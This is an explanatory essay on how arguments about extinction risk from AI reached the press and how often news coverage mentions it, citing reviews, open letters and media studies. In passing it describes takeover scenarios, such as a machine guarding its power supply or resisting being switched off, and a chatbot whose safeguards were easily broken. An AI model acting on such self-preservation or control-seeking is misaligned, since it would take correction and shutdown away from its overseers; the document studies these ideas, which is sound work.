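James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in October 2013. He had interviewed dozens of people in the field, and his central argument was Omohundro's about self-preservation and resources. Seth Baum reviewed the book on *Scientific American*'s guest blog. He wrote that the idea of AI as a bigger issue than climate change or nuclear weapons had so far stayed mainly within science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". Baum belonged to that circle, and Barrat had cited him in the book. The *Washington Post* columnist Miller told readers that if they read just one book about scary technological realities, it should be Barrat's.

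Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed Barrat's book for the *New Yorker*, and the Oxford Martin School later republished the review. He observed that most people dismissed worries about AI as "silly science-fiction drivel" that belonged in films like *The Terminator*. Marcus did not dismiss them, but he disputed part of the argument. Barrat had quoted Omohundro's remark that a smart enough chess robot might want to build a spaceship. Marcus replied that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, had shown no sign of trying to acquire anything.

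That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Deep Blue could represent only a chessboard, and Omohundro was writing about machines that understand the wider world. Marcus partly conceded this. He wrote that once computers could reprogram themselves, their goals might change, and nobody could rule out a contest over resources. "Barrat is right to ask," he concluded. Barrat, a filmmaker, had persuaded a sceptical academic to take the question seriously in a prestigious magazine, though he had to rely on the authority of the people he interviewed.

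### Russell's sentence under Hawking's name

Stuart Russell first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London. His audience was mostly retired people with no scientific training. Russell gave them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including the death of everyone, eternal life for everyone and a visit from a superior alien civilisation. He picked superintelligent AI, which he said would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He also asked them to imagine how the world would react to news that the aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and compared that with its reaction to AI.

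A Hollywood film helped Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, reach a larger audience. In April 2014 National Public Radio asked him to discuss *Transcendence*, a new film about AI. He had not seen it, so he went to a cinema during a stopover in Boston. In the film, activists who fear superintelligent AI shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. By the end, a computer containing the dead man's mind is threatening to take over the world.

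On 19 April the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, about the film *Transcendence*. The *Independent*, a British newspaper, ran a version on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. It argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". It also repeated Russell's line about the biggest event in human history and his analogy with aliens, and added a reply from humanity, "OK, call us when you get here".

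The *Independent* put only Hawking's name in the headline. Russell, the only author who worked on AI, had written two of the most quotable passages, but few readers had heard of him, while they knew Hawking. The news that reached most people was therefore that a great physicist feared AI. That drew more readers, but it also made it easy to reply that he was no expert on AI.

The article was more measured than the stories about it. The four scientists discussed autonomous weapons and economic disruption before turning to machines that nobody could control. They mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as a symptom of heavy investment, and expected later achievements to dwarf it. The technology site TechRadar headlined its story *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* and illustrated it with a picture of Cortana, the video-game character after whom Microsoft named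 its own assistant.

The four authors complained in the *Independent* that hardly anyone studied these issues seriously outside four non-profit institutes, which they named. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) announced. The newspaper's notes on the authors listed their professorships, prizes and books but not this connection. A place on an advisory board is a small interest to declare, and the complaint was probably fair, but a sceptic might have wanted to know that the appeal for research came partly from people connected to the places that would do it.

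### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

Two months later Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant. One anxious sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests working out how to tame an owl first, and Bostrom dedicated the book to him. Despite its difficulty, the book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* science bestseller list that August.

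Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, had just recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The London *Times* printed the headline "Artificial intelligence 'may wipe out the human race'". In October Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The following January Bill Gates said he was worried too, and he later said he would highly recommend the book. Citing these endorsements became the standard way to introduce the subject. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a review of several books, begins by appealing to "a number of eminent scientists and technologists" and then quotes Musk's remark about the demon.

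Most reviewers of Bostrom's book were respectful. *The Economist* thought much of it was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but called its implications "far-reaching enough to deserve hard thinking". The *Financial Times* found some of the language opaque but the main point convincing. The *Guardian* noted that people had first been disappointed by AI in the 1960s, yet advised against dismissing the possibility. *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summed up Bostrom's advice as "We better be damn careful" and traced the fear back to the golems of the Talmud.

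Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, gave the fullest assessment in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review for the journal *Futures*. He called Bostrom's book "by far the best work on these issues to date". He thought it decisively refuted what Bostrom called the null hypothesis, that nobody need take AI's future risks seriously today. But he found little concrete advice on what governments or companies should do, and he did not think Bostrom had settled whether machine intelligence would grow explosively.

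Bostrom had proposed that the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Human engineers supply the effort at first, but past what he called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it. If the effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no intelligence explosion.

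Almost everything therefore depends on the difficulty, which nobody had measured. Brundage quoted Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, who suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which also raises doubts about the effort side of the ratio. The economist Robin Hanson saw no way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, since intelligence depends on many separate skills. Brundage still considered the possibility strong enough to justify research.

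Brundage was irritated by the many newspaper opinion pieces that claimed to debunk the fears of Musk and Gates by listing things that current AI could not do. Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but argued that making them safe might take decades too. One article in Brundage's references, from *Business Insider*, offered seven reasons why Musk was wrong to expect robots to wipe people out. Musk's fame had brought the argument to readers who would never have finished Bostrom's book, but it also let critics respond to a remark by Musk without addressing the book.

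In January 2015, *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better", which reported Bengio's doubts about superintelligence. Marcus (2014) was less dismissive in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*. He wrote that Hawking and Musk had a point but that the danger was many decades off, and that people were already handing a lot of power to automated systems.

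The most hostile review was by Searle, who had been in the bar with Joy and Kurzweil in 1998 and made the same objection in the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that superintelligent computers were not a real danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) singles out these words. The Hedgehog Review (2014) described Searle's review as an attempt to reassure the public. Searle meant that computers lack consciousness and therefore cannot really want anything. That may be true, but Omohundro's chess robot would guard its power supply without wanting anything in Searle's sense.

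MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) complained that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called AI a tool and not a threat, had barely engaged with Bostrom's ideas. It blamed stereotypes on both sides, saying that people who know AI from films see researchers as mad scientists, while researchers who spend their days testing image software see people like Bostrom and Hawking as technophobes afraid of an "evil robot uprising". MIRI was a party to this dispute, but its description fits much of the coverage.

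*The Terminator* made this worse, because its machines are enemies and the four-step argument does not involve enemies. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave a better illustration when he told the *Telegraph* that an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The newspaper still assured readers in its headline that the threat was not just a Hollywood fantasy. Writers who wanted to be taken seriously kept mentioning films to explain that they were not describing the same scenarios. Wilks, an AI researcher, suspected that films had influenced the idea from the start, and argued that science fiction had helped to motivate its revival in Bostrom's book.

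In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, published the first large collective statement, an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Many AI researchers signed it, alongside Hawking and Musk. The letter was comparatively cautious. It praised the benefits of AI and referred mildly to "potential pitfalls", so people with no fear of extinction could easily sign it. Musk then gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom. Canada's CBC reported that "Stephen Hawking and other researchers" said AI must turn its focus to safety.

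### A respectable book

When Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, part of the praise on its back cover was for his standing in AI. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, called himself a convert and added, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." Bengio, whose doubts *Popular Science* had cited against Gates, called the book essential reading for anyone who cared about the future.

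*Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, a blog that Russell had cited, treated Russell's book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing about. *Superintelligence* had served that purpose before, but it was written by a philosopher and was "unabashedly a weird book". The reviewer could imagine his mother reading Russell and nodding along, because "it's by a famous professor! I'm sure he knows his stuff!" When he went back to look for the strange scenarios, they were all still there but no longer sounded strange.

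Russell's book was respectable partly because he was a professor and partly because of the way he made the argument, which he had changed from Bostrom's. As the same reviewer pointed out, he defended a much weaker claim than Bostrom's main ones. He argued that if progress continued, machines would at some point become smarter than people, and that people should worry about that. He did not assume that intelligence would shoot up overnight or that a machine would invent swarms of tiny robots. He also started from things readers already knew, such as social media and self-driving cars, and showed that a system doing exactly what it was told could still do harm. His usual example of a superintelligent machine was Robbie, a household robot that runs errands for a woman called Harriet.

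The reviewer thought this had a drawback. Russell's chapter on misuse relied on scares about deepfakes and biased algorithms that the press had already exaggerated, and alarming examples obscured careful qualifications. Readers already believed that AI was dangerous because of those scares, which made them receptive to Russell's own reasons for concern.

Russell's book also had critics. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed it for *Nature*. Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie wrote that he struggled to find any intelligence in such a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that common sense and values are part of general intelligence, so a truly intelligent machine would have them, which directly contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The London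 *Times* reviewer found the technical parts of the book too hard and the philosophical parts too easy. These critics could not tell Russell that he did not know how AI worked, as many had told Musk, so they had to say which step of his argument they rejected.

### Thirty thousand names, then one sentence

On 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but it also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and it did not mention extinction by name. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, and Time put the total at more than 30,000 signatures in a profile of Russell. He told the magazine that "humanity returned to the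 office" at the end of March, a reference to the email version of his alien analogy, in which humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

Anyone could sign the letter online, so the total shows that it was popular but is weak evidence of expert opinion. People soon forgot the difference, and a 2026 podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, referred to "more than 30,000 experts".

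The letter's ambition also made it easy to attack, because readers could accept the danger and still think a pause was useless. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid, which people would presumably try to deflect, and complained that the actual reaction to superintelligence had been denial, mockery and resignation. A year later, Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) argued that being able to imagine something terrible "does not mean it will happen".

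David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested that a single sentence would draw a broader consensus than a long letter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation in San Francisco, published a sentence of 22 words. Its signatories called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. In an accompanying note, the center explained that people still found it difficult to speak up about extreme risks. The sentence gave no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about these.

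The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Peter Norvig's signature is better evidence of his view than the textbook he co-wrote. Ian Goodfellow signed too, though his textbook on deep learning had no chapter on existential risk.

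The headlines the next day or so show what editors took from this.

| Outlet | Headline | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" | industry |
| *Washington Post* | "AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say" | industry |
| *The Verge* | "Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction' in 22-word statement" | both |
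| *Ars Technica* | "OpenAI execs warn of 'risk of extinction' from artificial intelligence in new open letter" | one company |

All four editors quoted the word "extinction" from the signatories, so journalists did not invent the extinction story in this case. The *Post* did exaggerate by writing "on par with nukes", which suggests that AI and nuclear war are equally dangerous. The signatories had put both on a list of priorities, which is compatible with thinking extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war. The larger change was that three of the headlines attributed the warning to the executives and left out the professors.

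A warning from an executive makes a better story, since it is odd for a company to say that its product might kill everyone, but such a warning is also easier to distrust. Within days *The Atlantic* ran an article called "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", and others suspected a bid for publicity or for regulation that would suit large companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch and other critics wanted scientists to concentrate on known harms.

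Critics had dismissed Hawking and Gates for not understanding neural networks. They couldn't reasonably say that about Hinton or Bengio, so they questioned the speakers' motives instead. That suspicion is fair when the speaker is a company with something to sell. It fits the professors badly, especially Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could talk freely about the risks. When editors put executives in the headline, they featured the least trustworthy of the available sources.

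Some writers kept the word "existential" but changed its meaning. An article in Fortune (July 2023) argued that AI was an existential danger in the philosophical sense rather than the apocalyptic one, because people who let algorithms decide on hiring and lending would gradually lose the ability to make such decisions. Burck had reported the same fear in the same magazine in 1964.

The suspicion of companies also gave the original argument a new audience on the left. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a newsletter post about an article for the American socialist magazine, responds to the common suggestion that people could unplug a dangerous machine. It argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would be reluctant to turn it off. Unplugging the New York Stock Exchange would be easier. This version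 of the argument's third step requires much less of the machine, because a profitable company would resist the shutdown.

### From a bestseller to the general news

In a March 2026 podcast, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said the public had moved on. People had started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". This seems accurate about the mood after 2023 but exaggerated, since the podcast's guest had published a bestseller on the subject six months earlier.

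Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom had hedged nearly everything and Russell had kept to modest claims, but Soares and Yudkowsky put an unqualified prediction in the title and called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book appeared in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Reviewers were sharply divided. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found it clear, though hard to accept, while the science writer Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, harshly criticized both the book and the movement behind it. Yudkowsky had no degree or university post, so he could lend the argument little authority. The book sold anyway, which suggests that after ChatGPT readers no longer needed to see a physicist's name on an article about superintelligence before they would look at it.

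Editors still liked famous names eleven years after the *Independent* had picked out Hawking. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its list of worries began with people becoming economically obsolete and ended with human extinction. Hinton and Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. But the Associated Press led its story with Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, who had no connection to AI research.

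The coverage changed again between July and September 2026. AI companies disclosed incidents involving their own systems, employees wrote public letters, a researcher resigned, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay. Together these events made extinction a general news story. Until then, reporters had mostly covered the risk when somebody published a book or collected signatures, and readers could treat it as a forecast that might be wrong. The incidents were far less serious than human extinction, but they had already happened, so journalists could check the details in a way they couldn't check a prediction.

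The speakers that summer also differed in what they stood to lose. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary, and employees who criticise their company in public may damage their careers. Both have inside knowledge that Hawking could not have had, and they are harder to dismiss as salesmen. Amodei's position was more ambiguous because he had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 and gone on building the technology. A reader could take his essay as a warning from someone who had worked closely with the systems, or as a chief executive's attempt to influence the rules for his own industry.

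## How much news coverage is about extinction, and in what tone?

In a count covering 27 countries from 2022 to 2024, about 3% of news articles on AI mentioned an existential risk. Older counts found more hope than fear in the coverage as a whole. Anyone who followed the news in May 2023 or the summer of 2026 could easily conclude that doom dominates the coverage, because people tend to remember those headlines and forget the articles about chip prices and homework.

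Such counts are fairly rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only about eight (3.2%) analysed news. Almost none of the empirical work dealt with AGI. The review searched for work on public attitudes, so it probably missed some content analyses, but there is still little evidence for a claim that people make so confidently.

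### Three decades of the *New York Times*

The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), which covers more than three million articles published in the *New York Times* between January 1986 and mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's outlook on AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed. The list included the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

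Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage began rising sharply in late 2009, and both kinds of article increased. AI's share of the newspaper's articles was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, according to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the study.

The fear of losing control grew faster than the rest, more than tripling as a share of articles on AI between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. But it was mentioned only 231 times in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the trend a lot. The list also had a separate entry for a singularity that harms humanity, so some articles about extinction may have been counted there.

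Fast and Horvitz's coding rule was also lenient, because it counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers ticked it. When they tested the rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught did not express that fear. Requiring two votes removed all of these false positives but missed 41% of the real cases. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, the true number of mentions was closer to 190 than 231.

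The rise itself is probably real. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend between 2010 and 2015 when they trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts. AI researchers had also given the newspaper something to write about. In 2009 the *Times* ran a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where a panel of computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel, and he and Fast mention the story in their paper as one event that came just before coverage took off.

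A regular reader could therefore have noticed more frightening articles every year while the newspaper's coverage of AI stayed mostly cheerful.

### Ethics as a niche subject

In the years just before ChatGPT, journalists wrote increasingly about the ethics of AI but rarely about its most extreme risks, according to studies summarised in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022). Chuan, Tsai and Cho found that American newspapers paid more attention to AI ethics from 2018, though it remained a niche topic compared with business. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević looked only at English-language articles about ethical problems, where one might expect to find discussion of extinction. The most common issues were prejudice in data, privacy and transparency, and the most common application was the self-driving car.

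In the German press, Fischer and Puschmann found more than twice as many articles on the opportunities of AI as on its risks. When journalists wrote about risk, they mostly meant that the population did not understand AI well enough. None of the studies in the summary found particularly negative coverage. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites another analysis of tone, which also did not support the idea that news about AI is negative.

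The choice of sources may explain some of this. Kieslich and colleagues report that companies dominated the coverage in several countries, and that only 4% of the articles in the German and British samples cited anyone from civil society. A company launching a product has little reason to bring up extinction. After May 2023, relying on company sources could instead have increased coverage of extinction, since the heads of the leading AI companies had by then signed a statement about it.

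### Forty-three thousand articles from 27 countries

The most complete figures on coverage of existential risk come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a world news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 keywords. After excluding company blogs and outlets without a political rating, they were able to download 42,853 articles.

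The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad, and then to list every harm in them, each in one sentence. It listed 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. More than six in ten articles on AI therefore reported no harm, at least by the model's classification. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o used those categories to sort the rest.

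Allaham and colleagues gave each risk as a share of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. The last column below gives each risk as a share of all 42,853 articles. An article can appear in several rows.

| Risk | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all articles on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance | 14.2% | 5.4% |
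| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Abusive, violent or sexual content | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Jobs and the economy came up three and a half times as often as existential risk, and privacy and bias each came up nearly twice as often. But existential risk came up almost four times as often as environmental damage, which surprised the researchers because AI uses so much energy. They called existential risk a small but "not entirely insignificant" part of the coverage, which seems about right.

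The 7.2% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. Besides extinction, the category includes a loss of control that ends in war or cyber conflict. GPT-4o also over-counted. In the hand-sorted sample, the researchers put 38 harms in the existential category. The model found 95% of them, but a quarter of what it labelled existential belonged elsewhere, so it must have applied the label about 48 times. If it over-counted at that rate everywhere, the true share would be 5.7% of the articles reporting a harm, or 2.2% of all articles on AI.

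The instructions for the model, at least as printed in the paper's appendix, also contain a mistake. They define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness and transparency, which nearly repeats the definition of the ethics category just above. The model presumably relied on the category's name rather than the definition, since it still found 95% of the right cases, but the mistake may account for some of the wrong ones.

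The percentage also covers the whole 34-month sample, including the eleven months before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show short-term peaks. The share was probably many times higher in the week after the extinction statement of May 2023.

### Politics and geography

In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles reporting a harm, compared with 6.8% of left-wing outlets' articles reporting one. Allaham and colleagues took the political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website.

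By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets in Oceania reached 23.1%, but there were very few of them, and three articles out of thirteen would give that figure.

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used the same news database, the same period and GPT-4o again, so this is not an independent check. This time they used a different set of seven categories, from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The table gives six of them, as percentages of the articles from each country that reported a harm.

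| Country | Society, economy and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation | Privacy and security | System safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 31 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 37 | 38 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 19 |
| India | 29 | 35 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Australia | 35 | 39 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Israel | 25 | 35 | 26 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
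| South Africa | 45 | 33 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 18 |

The last column combines extinction with chatbot mistakes, systems that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems, so the American 20% overstates extinction's share. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American articles reporting a harm. If the two sets of categories are roughly comparable, existential risk makes up about a third of the American 20%.

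Except on privacy, the differences between countries were too large to be chance, but they may reflect the newspapers sampled rather than the countries. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 72% of the South African ones, so comparing Israel with South Africa mostly means comparing those two newspapers.

The American articles are more informative about politics, because there are nearly 8,000 of them from 69 outlets. Among articles that reported harms, 36% of those from right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content, compared with 25% of those from left-wing outlets. The two groups covered different kinds of cases. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots favoured the left, and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants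 of colour, and about police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant because of a faulty face match.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets differed in a similar way on system safety. In left-wing outlets, articles tended to be about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break. In right-wing outlets, they were more often about machines annihilating humanity or taking control of civilisation. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast rather than counts, but it agrees with the figures of 9.1% and 6.8% in their larger study. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles, and the biggest contributors among them were partisan sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters, so the pattern may not hold for conservative newspapers in general.

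Earlier research on how outlets' politics relate to their AI coverage was inconclusive. According to the six-country study's literature review, Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed bias and privacy. In 2023, Roe and Perkins found no strong political divide in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

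### Brazil after the extinction statement

Nearly all of this research is about articles in English. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) covers 3,560 articles in Portuguese from 13 popular Brazilian news sites, all with AI as a central subject. The articles date from July 2023, a month after the extinction statement, to February 2024. Hernandes and Corsi used software to group them by the words they share.

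The largest group, with 1,089 articles, was about AI at work. Another 632 were about new products and how to use them, and 342 were about finance, including the soaring value of the chipmaker Nvidia. Articles on society made up about a quarter of the total, and most of those were about deepfakes, other misuse and elections. Extinction did not have a group of its own, although OpenAI's dismissal and rehiring of its chief executive, Sam Altman, did (143 articles), as did an illustrated book that lost its place in a literary prize because the artist had used AI.

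Brazilian journalists may still have mentioned extinction. This method groups articles by their main subject, so it would miss a paragraph on extinction even if one appeared in each of a hundred articles about OpenAI. But if extinction had dominated the news in Brazil that winter, it would almost certainly have formed its own group.

### Three per cent of what?

Two people can disagree about how much of the same coverage is doom because they divide by different totals. If a newspaper published 1,000 articles on AI in a year and matched the averages in the 27-country study, about 380 would report some harm and 28 would mention an existential risk.

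The studies above did not count front pages, so the next numbers are invented. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 articles reach the front page, and 10 of those are about existential risk, since editors like a warning from a famous scientist. If the front page carries six stories a day, that makes 2,190 front-page stories in the year. Existential risk then accounts for:

- 2.8% of all articles on AI (28 of 1,000)
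- about 7% of articles that report a harm from AI (28 of 380)
- 25% of front-page articles on AI (10 of 40)
- about 0.5% of all front-page articles (10 of 2,190)

All four figures describe the same newspaper in the same year. Someone who reads only the front page would come across extinction in one AI story out of four and might well feel that the press was obsessed with it, while a daily reader of the business and technology pages would hardly see it. None of the four figures is high enough to say that extinction dominates the coverage.

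The first figure depends on what counts as an article on AI. The 41 keywords in the 27-country study include "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so a headset review could be counted and lower the share of existential risk. Hernandes and Corsi, by contrast, dropped about half of the articles they had collected because those only mentioned AI in passing.

The share also depends on what counts as mentioning the risk. The 27-country study counted articles with as little as one sentence about it, so 2.8% is a generous estimate of how many articles were *about* existential risk. An article that brought up extinction to ridicule the idea would probably count too. For example, the 2015 magazine article that told readers AI researchers knew better than Bill Gates would have been counted together with Gates's warning.

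An article's tone can also alarm readers when its topic isn't extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites research by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who traced "AI anxiety" in the news to journalists presenting AI as something opaque that acts by itself, outside human control. An article about hiring software written in that style would be classified under bias, but it could leave a reader with much the same unease as an article about extinction. Films may add to this impression. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of people had seen none of the listed films about AI, which included *The Terminator*.

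### Whose articles, and when

Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their sample has nothing from Latin America, and 43% of it comes from the United States. For countries such as India and Nigeria, it includes only English-language articles, which a minority of people there read.

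Every article also counts the same, however many people read it. In the American part of the six-country study, *Forbes* supplied 836 articles and the *New York Times* 366. A *Forbes* post that a few hundred people opened has the same weight as a story at the top of the *Times* home page. Stories about extinction probably attract more readers than stories about enterprise software. If so, extinction made up a larger share of what people read than of what journalists wrote, but nobody can work out how much larger from article counts.

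All of these samples end by October 2024. They include the coverage that followed the extinction statement of May 2023, but they stop almost a year before Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller and well before AI companies began disclosing serious incidents in July 2026. The 3% figure for 2022 to 2024 therefore doesn't rule out a much higher one for the summer of 2026.

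## What did AI researchers say against the arguments?

Most AI researchers who publicly rejected the arguments did so briefly, in interviews, talks and online comments. Stuart Russell collected their objections and answered them in a chapter of his 2019 book. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a version of the chapter for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he thought some of them hardly worth refuting, such as the objection that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. In a passage of the book that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that reasonable objections might exist but that he had "yet to see such an objection". That is too strong, because several objections have better forms than the ones he answered, and a few of his replies fail.

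### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms from those in use. Translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

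Ng's remark about Mars became famous without the reasoning behind it. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". But he came close to accepting the subject as legitimate when he told a conference, according to Fortune (2016), that he had no objection to committees on it but didn't want to be on one.

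Russell replied that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes, as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while researchers are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

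This answers Ng's one-liner, but not everything he said in the interview. He also said that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. The asteroid comparison doesn't address that, because engineers would know what they were trying to deflect. Russell's own research is a better answer. The off-switch result in the fourth edition of his textbook didn't require a superintelligent machine, and it is the kind of work that Ng thought nobody could usefully do yet.

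### Horns, elephants and coffee

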